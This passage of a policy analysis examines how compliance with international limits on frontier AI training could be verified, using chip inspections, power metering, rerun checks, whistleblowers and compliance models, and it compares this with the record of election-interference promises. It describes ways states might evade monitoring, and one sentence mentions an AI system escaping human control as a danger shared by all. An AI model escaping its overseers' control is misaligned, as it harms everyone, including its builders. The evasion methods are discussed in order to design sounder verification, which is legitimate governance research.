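If an agreement limited each training run to 10²⁷ operations, anyone trying to break it within a few years would need a site big enough for satellites to notice. A thousand chips in an ordinary-looking building could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ in a month. As algorithms improve, governments would have to lower the limit to prevent the same dangerous abilities, and would then have to find smaller sites.

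These figures also hold only if nobody is trying to hide anything. A state might disguise the cooling equipment or put it underground, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Electricity records might help, because a data centre uses a lot of power at a steady rate. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories do the same, and the utility that keeps the records may belong to the state under suspicion. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several distant sites, so each site could be small.

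### Checking what the known chips are doing

Inspectors could visit declared data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as "currently deployable" and points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines visits to nuclear sites with records, cameras and satellite images. But inspections take a lot of staff and cannot be continuous. Inspectors can count the chips in a hall but can't see what they are computing.

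*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that cloud companies report each customer's total computing work to the American export-control agency or accredited auditors twice a year, with billing and usage records as evidence. The obvious weakness is that the companies being inspected keep the records. The reports are also so infrequent that 10,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations and sit idle for months before the next one was due.

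Inspectors would therefore need to compare the logs with something the company doesn't control. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe several ways to do this:

- Power meters would show whether the chips used more electricity than the declared work requires. The estimate is imprecise, so a small undeclared job could go unnoticed.
- Devices on the network cables would record a sample of the data passing between chips. The most thorough version requires new hardware next to the chips, and inspectors could not read encrypted traffic without the key.
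- Inspectors could repeat part of the training. The developer would save copies of the model as it trained, and inspectors would choose a stretch at random, rerun it on chips they trust and see whether they got roughly the same result. A cheat may be able to forge copies that pass.
- The chips themselves could keep a signed record of what they ran. This would reveal the most, but an expert might break into the chip and falsify the record.

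The last weakness may be the most expensive to fix. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a draft treaty, says a determined state could probably defeat the security of current chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing just four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

Any recording device also has to satisfy two governments that distrust each other. The inspecting government wants proof that nobody has tampered with the device, and the inspected government wants proof that it isn't a spying tool. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record a data centre's traffic in a way both could trust. So far the design is only an outline, and someone would still have to work out from the recorded traffic whether the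 activity was allowed.

None of these checks covers a secret site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a state could use a small hidden cluster to develop forbidden methods, then apply them in a large declared one. Inspectors who reviewed the declared training might notice a new method that nobody could explain, but they would see nothing if the state also did the training in secret.

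### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Hiding a data centre requires trusting many people, including researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware sellers, any of whom might reveal an undeclared site, as Scher and colleagues note. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, what their employer has told inspectors, so that they can recognise a lie. Regular in-person meetings with inspectors would make it harder for a government to silence employees, and rewards might encourage them to speak.

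Such a programme needs no new technology, so states could set it up sooner than most of the technical checks. How well it would work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A site of 1,000 chips needs few staff, and an engineer in an authoritarian country may face prison for talking. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that states would sign such a treaty only if many people were already worried about AI, and that some of those people would probably come forward. That seems more likely in a company than in a secret military programme, whose staff may have joined because they believe in it. Inspectors could also interview employees and look for inconsistencies, but this works only if employees can't lie convincingly.

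Intelligence agencies can check compliance without the other side's permission by intercepting messages, recruiting informants and watching for unusual purchases of chips. Baker and colleagues list the drawbacks: spying is more adversarial than agreed inspection, its effectiveness is uncertain, and other countries find it hard to verify the results.

Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually combine these methods into several largely independent checks, each making up for weaknesses in the others, but that people could probably get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Koopmanschap and Barten are more worried about hidden chips, because inspectors who can't find them would monitor only what a state chooses to show. The two assessments are compatible. Making the technical checks harder to evade mostly depends on research that money could speed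 up, but better meters and cables won't reveal a building that nobody knows about.

Even solid proof of an illegal training run might not show who was responsible. The chips could belong to a cloud company that didn't know what its customer was doing, and the customer could be a private firm or a front for its government. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations on their own computers or territory. These companies and governments would normally be able to notice a violation before foreign inspectors did, so failing to report it would be evidence that they were involved.

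## How far the election record predicts the fate of frontier AI agreements

A limit on training frontier models would require far more of companies and governments than anything they have promised about elections. The election promises are still useful evidence, because many of the same parties made them. The last row of the table covers frontier AI, for comparison. The table's ratings are rough judgements of how far each promise required a party to do something it would not have done anyway.

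| Promise | Kind | Who made it | Cost of keeping it | Who could verify it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich accord, 2024 | Defence | 27 technology companies | Low | Nobody audited the reports; outsiders could test some products | Twelve companies answered the Brennan Center; the promises expired after 2024 |
| EU code on disinformation, 2018 | Defence | Companies, with legal backing since 2025 | Low at first, now moderate | Since the law: auditors, researchers and the European Commission | X left; the TikTok case over Romania's election is still open |
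| G7 response framework, 2024 | Response | G7 governments and the EU | Low | Outsiders see only what members publish | One joint statement about an influence campaign |
| Xi's assurance to Biden, 2023 | Restraint | The Chinese government | Low for the presidential race, higher for Congress | American intelligence and companies, in part | China probably stayed out of the presidential race, but not the congressional ones |
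| Memoranda on information manipulation, 2024 | Defence | The United States and partner governments | Low | The partners | The United States ended them in 2025 |
| American post-election assessments | Response | The US government | Low | Anyone, for the deadlines | Late for 2020; unpublished for 2024 |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Limits on a company's own models | 16 AI companies | Low to publish a framework, possibly high to hold back a model | Anyone can see whether a framework exists; nobody has to check the tests | Nine of the 16 published a framework on time |

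Apart from the European law, none of these promises gave an outside body the right to inspect anything. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, the treaty organisation carries out both routine and special inspections, as Dai points out. Companies mostly failed by never reporting or by ceasing to report, while governments failed by abandoning their promises, missing deadlines or denying what others had found.

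It is easy to build a pessimistic argument on this record:

1. Keeping the election promises cost little.
2. Even so, the parties reported on them only in part, outsiders could rarely verify them, and some parties dropped them.
3. Keeping a frontier AI agreement would cost much more.
4. Parties are less likely to keep a promise if keeping it costs more.

Frontier AI agreements will therefore fare worse. The weakest part of this argument is the claim that parties comply less when an agreement demands more of them, though it seems like common sense.

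The closest published comparison appears to be *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025), a report for the Paris Peace Forum that draws lessons for AI from two decades of international cyber policy rather than from elections. It lists the agreement that international law applies to digital technology among the achievements, and slow results and weak enforcement among the problems. It includes the manipulation of public opinion among malicious uses of AI, but focuses mainly on cyberattacks.

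### Were the election promises cheap?

Many signatories of the Munich accord agreed to do little that was new for them, and the G7 governments mostly had to appoint officials, hold meetings and write reports.

A good record of keeping promises is hard to interpret when the promises demand little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this point in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, arguing against scholars who had found that states usually keep their treaties with little enforcement. Downs and his colleagues imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to the music budget have done any harm. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and to fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched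 to easier pieces. Governments also choose what to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break.

The election record is different because the parties often did badly on easy tasks. Fewer than half of the Munich signatories answered a letter asking what they had done. If the parties failed at easy tasks because they lacked the ability, they will do worse on harder ones, but if they didn't bother because they thought nobody was paying attention, scrutiny might improve their performance. The pessimistic argument assumes that they can't or won't perform, but much of the record could be explained equally well by a lack of scrutiny.

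Two of the promises were also harder to keep than they look. Keeping Xi's assurance would have required a significant sacrifice if it covered Congress. The American memoranda cost little money, but the Trump administration objected to this kind of work on principle, so a larger budget or a better design would probably not have saved them.

### Did the parties break their promises?

A missing report does not prove a broken promise, and even a full record of conduct can be hard to turn into a rate of compliance. The legal scholar Louis Henkin wrote that nations observe "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time". Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, largely shared his outlook but pointed out that nobody had supplied evidence for his claim. They asked how one would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of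 Iran and Kuwait. The same problem arises with China, which apparently interfered in some congressional races in 2024 but left most alone, a record that cannot sensibly be expressed as a percentage.

Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to comply with treaties, and give reasons why this is plausible. Governments don't have time to reconsider every commitment, so officials tend to follow the existing rule. States also negotiate treaties until the terms roughly suit them, often over many years and with many ministries involved. Officials also generally feel they ought to obey the law.

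A treaty on frontier AI would go through ministries, lawyers and probably legislatures, which would give its parties more reasons to keep it. Hardly any of this applied to election promises such as Xi's private assurance or the companies' voluntary accord. The election record is little help in judging how strong those reasons are, because it contains almost no treaties.

When states break treaties, Chayes and Chayes think the usual causes are vague wording, a lack of capacity, and the time it takes for a policy to have an effect. Vague wording caused trouble in the election cases, including "interfere" in Xi's assurance and "as appropriate" in the Munich accord. A limit on AI training could be much more exact, for example by setting a maximum number of computing operations. But exact rules also create loopholes, and they can make treaties much longer. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear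 tests took up two or three pages, while the later American-Soviet treaty on strategic arms was the size of a telephone book.

A government's capacity to comply would matter more for an AI agreement than it did for promises not to interfere in elections. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and in principle any government can order its intelligence services not to interfere in an election. A limit on training AI models would also require governments to control private companies. Chayes and Chayes compare this kind of duty with treaties on air pollution, which a state can keep only by passing laws, writing regulations and enforcing them against power stations and drivers. A government could sign an AI treaty in good faith and still fail to notice that a customer of one of its cloud companies was breaking it.

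Even a promise that a party never meant to keep can change its conduct later. Finnemore and Hollis (2016), in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity*, describe norms as forming slowly, as incentives, persuasion and the wish to belong to a group change what people expect of each other. The Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Accords of 1975 without intending to honour their human rights provisions. Campaigners then used its signature against it, and over time it moved towards compliance.

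Something similar may be happening with the election promises. In 2026 civil society groups were still using the expired Munich text to press companies for more, and the European code gained legal weight seven years after companies first adopted it. But the process often fails, and Finnemore and Hollis say failure may even be the most common result. Russia helped write the United Nations norms on state conduct in cyberspace that the General Assembly endorsed in December 2015. That same month, according to *The End of Cyber Anarchy* (2021), Russia attacked Ukraine's power grid and left about 225,000 people without electricity for several hours.

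### Which frontier agreements would cost more?

Some agreements on frontier AI would require no more resources than the G7's work on elections. A warning channel needs a few officials on each side, and comparing methods for testing models needs some experts and a place to meet. For these agreements, the election record suggests that the parties will set up the visible parts and neglect the details. The Seoul commitments roughly fit this pattern, since more companies have published a safety framework than have let outsiders see how they apply it.

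A limit on training would be a much deeper agreement. Downs and colleagues explain why deeper agreements need heavier punishment for cheating, even when both sides benefit, and why beyond some depth no available punishment is enough. In their example, two countries agree to lower tariffs that start at 100%. Each would gain from a larger cut, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. With the payoffs they assume, two periods of retaliation against a cheater can sustain a cut of 5%, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

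Trade policy after 1945 fits this account. Under the original trade agreement, GATT, a government accused of breaking the rules could block the ruling against it, and members used sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, which could authorise retaliation almost automatically. The EU similarly backed its disinformation code with a law that carries large fines. It could do this because companies need access to the European market, but no government has that kind of authority over China or the United States.

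Some arms control treaties are counterexamples. The treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and the one that cut American and Soviet strategic warheads by about 40% were deep, but neither contained much enforcement. Downs and colleagues acknowledge such agreements but add that they may be less deep than they appear, because their depth is measured against the behaviour of a Soviet system that was collapsing. If they are right, a deep agreement with weak penalties is possible when the rivalry is fading. The rivalry between Washington and Beijing does not currently appear to be fading, despite the friendlier tone of their recent summits.

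### Does a higher cost make a broken promise more likely?

A simple model helps here. A party that cares only about the consequences keeps its promise if

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from breaking it

"Caught" has to mean that others have enough proof to impose the penalty, not just a suspicion. The numbers in the following table are invented for illustration, and one unit of gain or penalty is worth the same in every row.

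| Case | Gain | Chance of being caught | Penalty | Chance × penalty | Promise kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence operation, as now | 2 | 60% | 1 | 0.6 | No |
| Influence operation, always caught | 2 | 100% | 1 | 1 | No |
| Forbidden training run, watched by spies only | 100 | 50% | 150 | 75 | No |
| Forbidden training run, with inspections | 100 | 80% | 150 | 120 | Yes |
| Forbidden training run at a small hidden site | 100 | 20% | 150 | 30 | No |

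Inspections make the promise about the training run easier to keep than the election promise, even though the gain from the training run is fifty times as large. The influence operation is worth running even if investigators catch every one, because the penalty is so small, so better attribution would not deter it. In practice the people responsible lose some accounts, and a few of them may face sanctions or an indictment that never reaches court. To deter the training run, the chance of being caught has to be above two thirds, and whether inspectors can achieve that depends mostly on how well a state can hide its chips.

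Governments are more likely to break a promise that requires them to give up more, but only if detection and penalties stay the same. Governments negotiating a limit on AI training would know that they were asking for a bigger sacrifice, and could demand inspections that nobody demanded for election promises.

Penalties for breaking a frontier AI agreement would be hard to arrange. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a limit on training signed by China and the members of NATO, and assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips. A state's main reason to comply would then be the harm a breach would do to its reputation. The election record suggests this may be a weak deterrent. China denied its campaigns against American candidates, the United States left its memoranda with no partner publicly accusing it of bad faith, and neither suffered obvious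 consequences. A breach of a major treaty would attract more attention, but a government that has seen promises lapse this easily has some reason to doubt that reputation alone would restrain a rival.

Other governments also have to be willing to act on what they find. Chayes and Chayes describe how the Soviet Union built early-warning radars up to 400 kilometres inside its borders, although a 1972 treaty required them to be on the edge of its territory. The United States did not react, and some people thought this encouraged the Soviet Union to build its next radar, at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border.

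### What inspectors would see

Inspections have a cost that the simple model leaves out. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, study a state that might arm secretly and a rival that wants to monitor it. If we ignore the discount on future payoffs, the first state has no reason to cheat in secret as long as

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance, and therefore the most it can take away. G is what the cheat gains from success compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying. Success also counts as being caught in the formula, because Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone learns of a new weapon once it exists. That may be wrong for AI, because a government could keep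 a powerful model secret and use it for research or hacking, in which case punishment would depend entirely on detection.

In their model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, some imperfect level of monitoring would always be enough for a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. Deals fail because inspectors may also learn things that the inspecting state can use in a war, such as how strong a base's defences are or which officers are unhappy. A state may therefore refuse the openness its rival needs to check whether it is arming.

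Iraq is their clearest example. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes to make banned weapons, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections that took place could not convince the world that the programmes had stopped, and this contributed to the invasion of 2003.

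Promises not to interfere in elections are among the hardest to verify. To check Xi's assurance properly, American inspectors would have had to look inside China's intelligence services, and no government would allow that. This helps explain why Putin's 2020 offer of a mutual pledge included no way to check it.

Data centres should be easier to inspect. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to do less harm where civilian firms own the sites and a free press has already published much of the relevant information. Many large American data centres fit this description, but Chinese ones may not, so the same inspection could harm China more. In either country, an inspection could also expose trade secrets, customers' files and military work.

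How easily an agreement can be checked also depends on what it limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material, which takes place slowly in a few large plants, with a ban on making that material into bombs, which could happen quickly at many military bases. Inspectors could check the production ban with far less intrusion. A limit on very large training runs resembles the production ban, since the work needs big sites and takes weeks or months. A rule that humans must take part in every military decision that uses AI is more like the ban on making bombs.

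Coe and Vaynman also think warships are easier to limit than cyber weapons, because they are large and look different from civilian ships. A big cluster of chips is as visible as a warship, but the chips can switch from permitted to forbidden work within a day.

The naval treaties between the world wars show why this difference matters. Coe and Vaynman consider the limits on large warships the most successful arms control of the period, because governments could verify them by spying, without inspections. Downs and colleagues describe the same treaty system as full of violations. Two American aircraft carriers were close to 36,000 tons, over the limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than Japan had announced. According to a historian they cite, the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding to some it knew about.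 Both accounts can be right, because a spy can count battleships from the shore but can't easily weigh them. Inspectors who can count chips but can't see what they compute would have a similar problem.

### Why frontier AI might do better than elections

Concerns about free speech make promises to protect elections difficult to keep, but they hardly affect limits on AI training. A government that acts against a foreign influence operation may end up restricting what its own citizens say, and in the United States this fear helped end work against such operations altogether. Companies may complain that a limit on training is bad for business, but few voters would see it as an attack on their right to speak.

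Elections also have attackers who can plausibly deny responsibility, such as marketing firms, paid influencers and volunteers. This is less of a problem for frontier AI, because a group of volunteers that can run fake accounts can't run 100,000 advanced chips. The Munich accord and the G7 framework also did not include the states most often accused of interfering, whereas a frontier AI agreement signed by both China and the United States would bind the governments most able to break it.

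Inspectors would also have more ways to check compliance with a frontier AI agreement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 broad ways to check limits on research, which is harder to observe than a large training run. Many of them are unproven, but nobody has nearly as many ways to check whether a spy agency has stayed out of an election.

The most important difference may be that both sides share the danger of frontier AI. When Russia interferes in an American election, it hopes to gain what the United States loses. An AI system that escapes human control could harm everyone, including the country that built it. In the economist Li Gan's model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), this shared danger is why a pause can benefit both powers and why they might be willing to pay for monitoring. Gan assumes a 75% chance that development at full speed ends in catastrophe, and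 also considers a 25% chance. The shared interest would shrink if leaders thought the danger much smaller. Trump's opposition to global rules in November 2026, and his reluctance to risk the American lead, suggest that he may hold that view.

### Why it might do worse

A country would have much more to gain from cheating on a frontier AI agreement than from breaking a promise not to interfere in elections. A successful influence operation might help a friendly candidate, but the other side can try again at the next election. A country that secretly built a far more capable AI might gain a lead that its rival could never close.

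AI also changes faster than elections. Gan models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other, and asks how long each would have to respond if the other secretly resumed. If the country behind resumed at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. But Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the catch-up time would shrink as the pause continued, to less than six months after two years.

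As this warning time shrinks, the two countries have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the cost exceeds what the agreement is worth to them after about 19 months:

| Change to the example | How long an agreement can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do matching, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
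| Monitoring costs twice as much | No agreement is possible |

Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and they depend heavily on assumptions about how quickly computing power grows and what each government values. They still raise a serious problem for *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year American-Chinese pause, because neither improvement in the table would by itself make the agreement last that long. The EU took seven years to give its disinformation code legal weight, and a norm that took as long to develop would come too late. Limiting the growth of computing power as well would presumably give the two countries more time, but they would have to give up more under the agreement.

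A smaller American lead would also make an agreement harder to sustain. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Gan calculates that a trailing country with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and that deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

The small number of developers may be only a temporary advantage. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that more parties will be able to break an agreement as smaller training runs become dangerous. Frontier AI agreements would then begin to have the same trouble with outsiders that election promises have now.

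Parties can also leave legally, as the United States left its memoranda. Finke found that most of the earlier agreements on weapons and the environment that he examined specify how a state may withdraw but not what would show that the treaty had worked. He suggests four months' notice for withdrawing from a limit on training, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study required at least that much notice. Four months would give the other parties some time to react, but in Gan's example even the country that is behind would already have used up much of its warning time.

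Countries might also find it easier to agree on a limit than on when to lift it. Finnemore and Hollis note that people often accept the same rule for different reasons. China and the United States could agree to limit training even if one mainly feared losing control of AI and the other mainly feared its use by terrorists. But they would disagree about when it was safe to lift the limit, because each would be waiting for a different problem to be solved.

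### How much the record should change a forecast

Suppose someone initially thinks parties are as likely to keep an unverified promise on frontier AI as to break it. In 200 possible worlds, the parties would then keep such promises in 100 and break them in the other 100. Suppose also that an election record as poor as the real one would occur in 30 of the worlds where they keep their promises and in 60 of the worlds where they break them. These numbers are again only illustrative. Given the real record, we must be in one of those 90 worlds, and the parties keep their promises in 30 of them, so the probability that they would keep a promise on frontier AI falls from one in two to one in three.

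If the same record would appear in 30 worlds of each kind, the probability stays at one in two. Even a very bad record should change the forecast only if it is more likely in one kind of world than the other.

Two people who agree about what the election record shows can still disagree about frontier AI, because they may have started with different expectations. If the record is twice as likely when frontier AI agreements fail as when they hold, someone who began 80% confident that they would hold should fall to about 67%, and someone who began at 20% should fall to about 11%.

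A ratio of about two to one seems reasonable for unverified promises about frontier AI, because many of the same companies and governments are involved and they would again be judging their own conduct. The ratio should be much closer to one to one for an agreement with inspections and real penalties. Parties that neglected a promise nobody checked could behave quite differently under inspection, and almost none of the election promises involved inspections. The Seoul commitments are better evidence than the election record of what AI companies will do without checks, since they concern the same technology and some of the same decisions.

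The cases in the table are also not independent, so each row should not count as a separate piece of evidence. The same American administration ended the memoranda and left the 2024 assessment unpublished, so those two failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to two. Treating six election promises as independent, each with a ratio of two to one, would wrongly lower the probability from 50% to below 2%.
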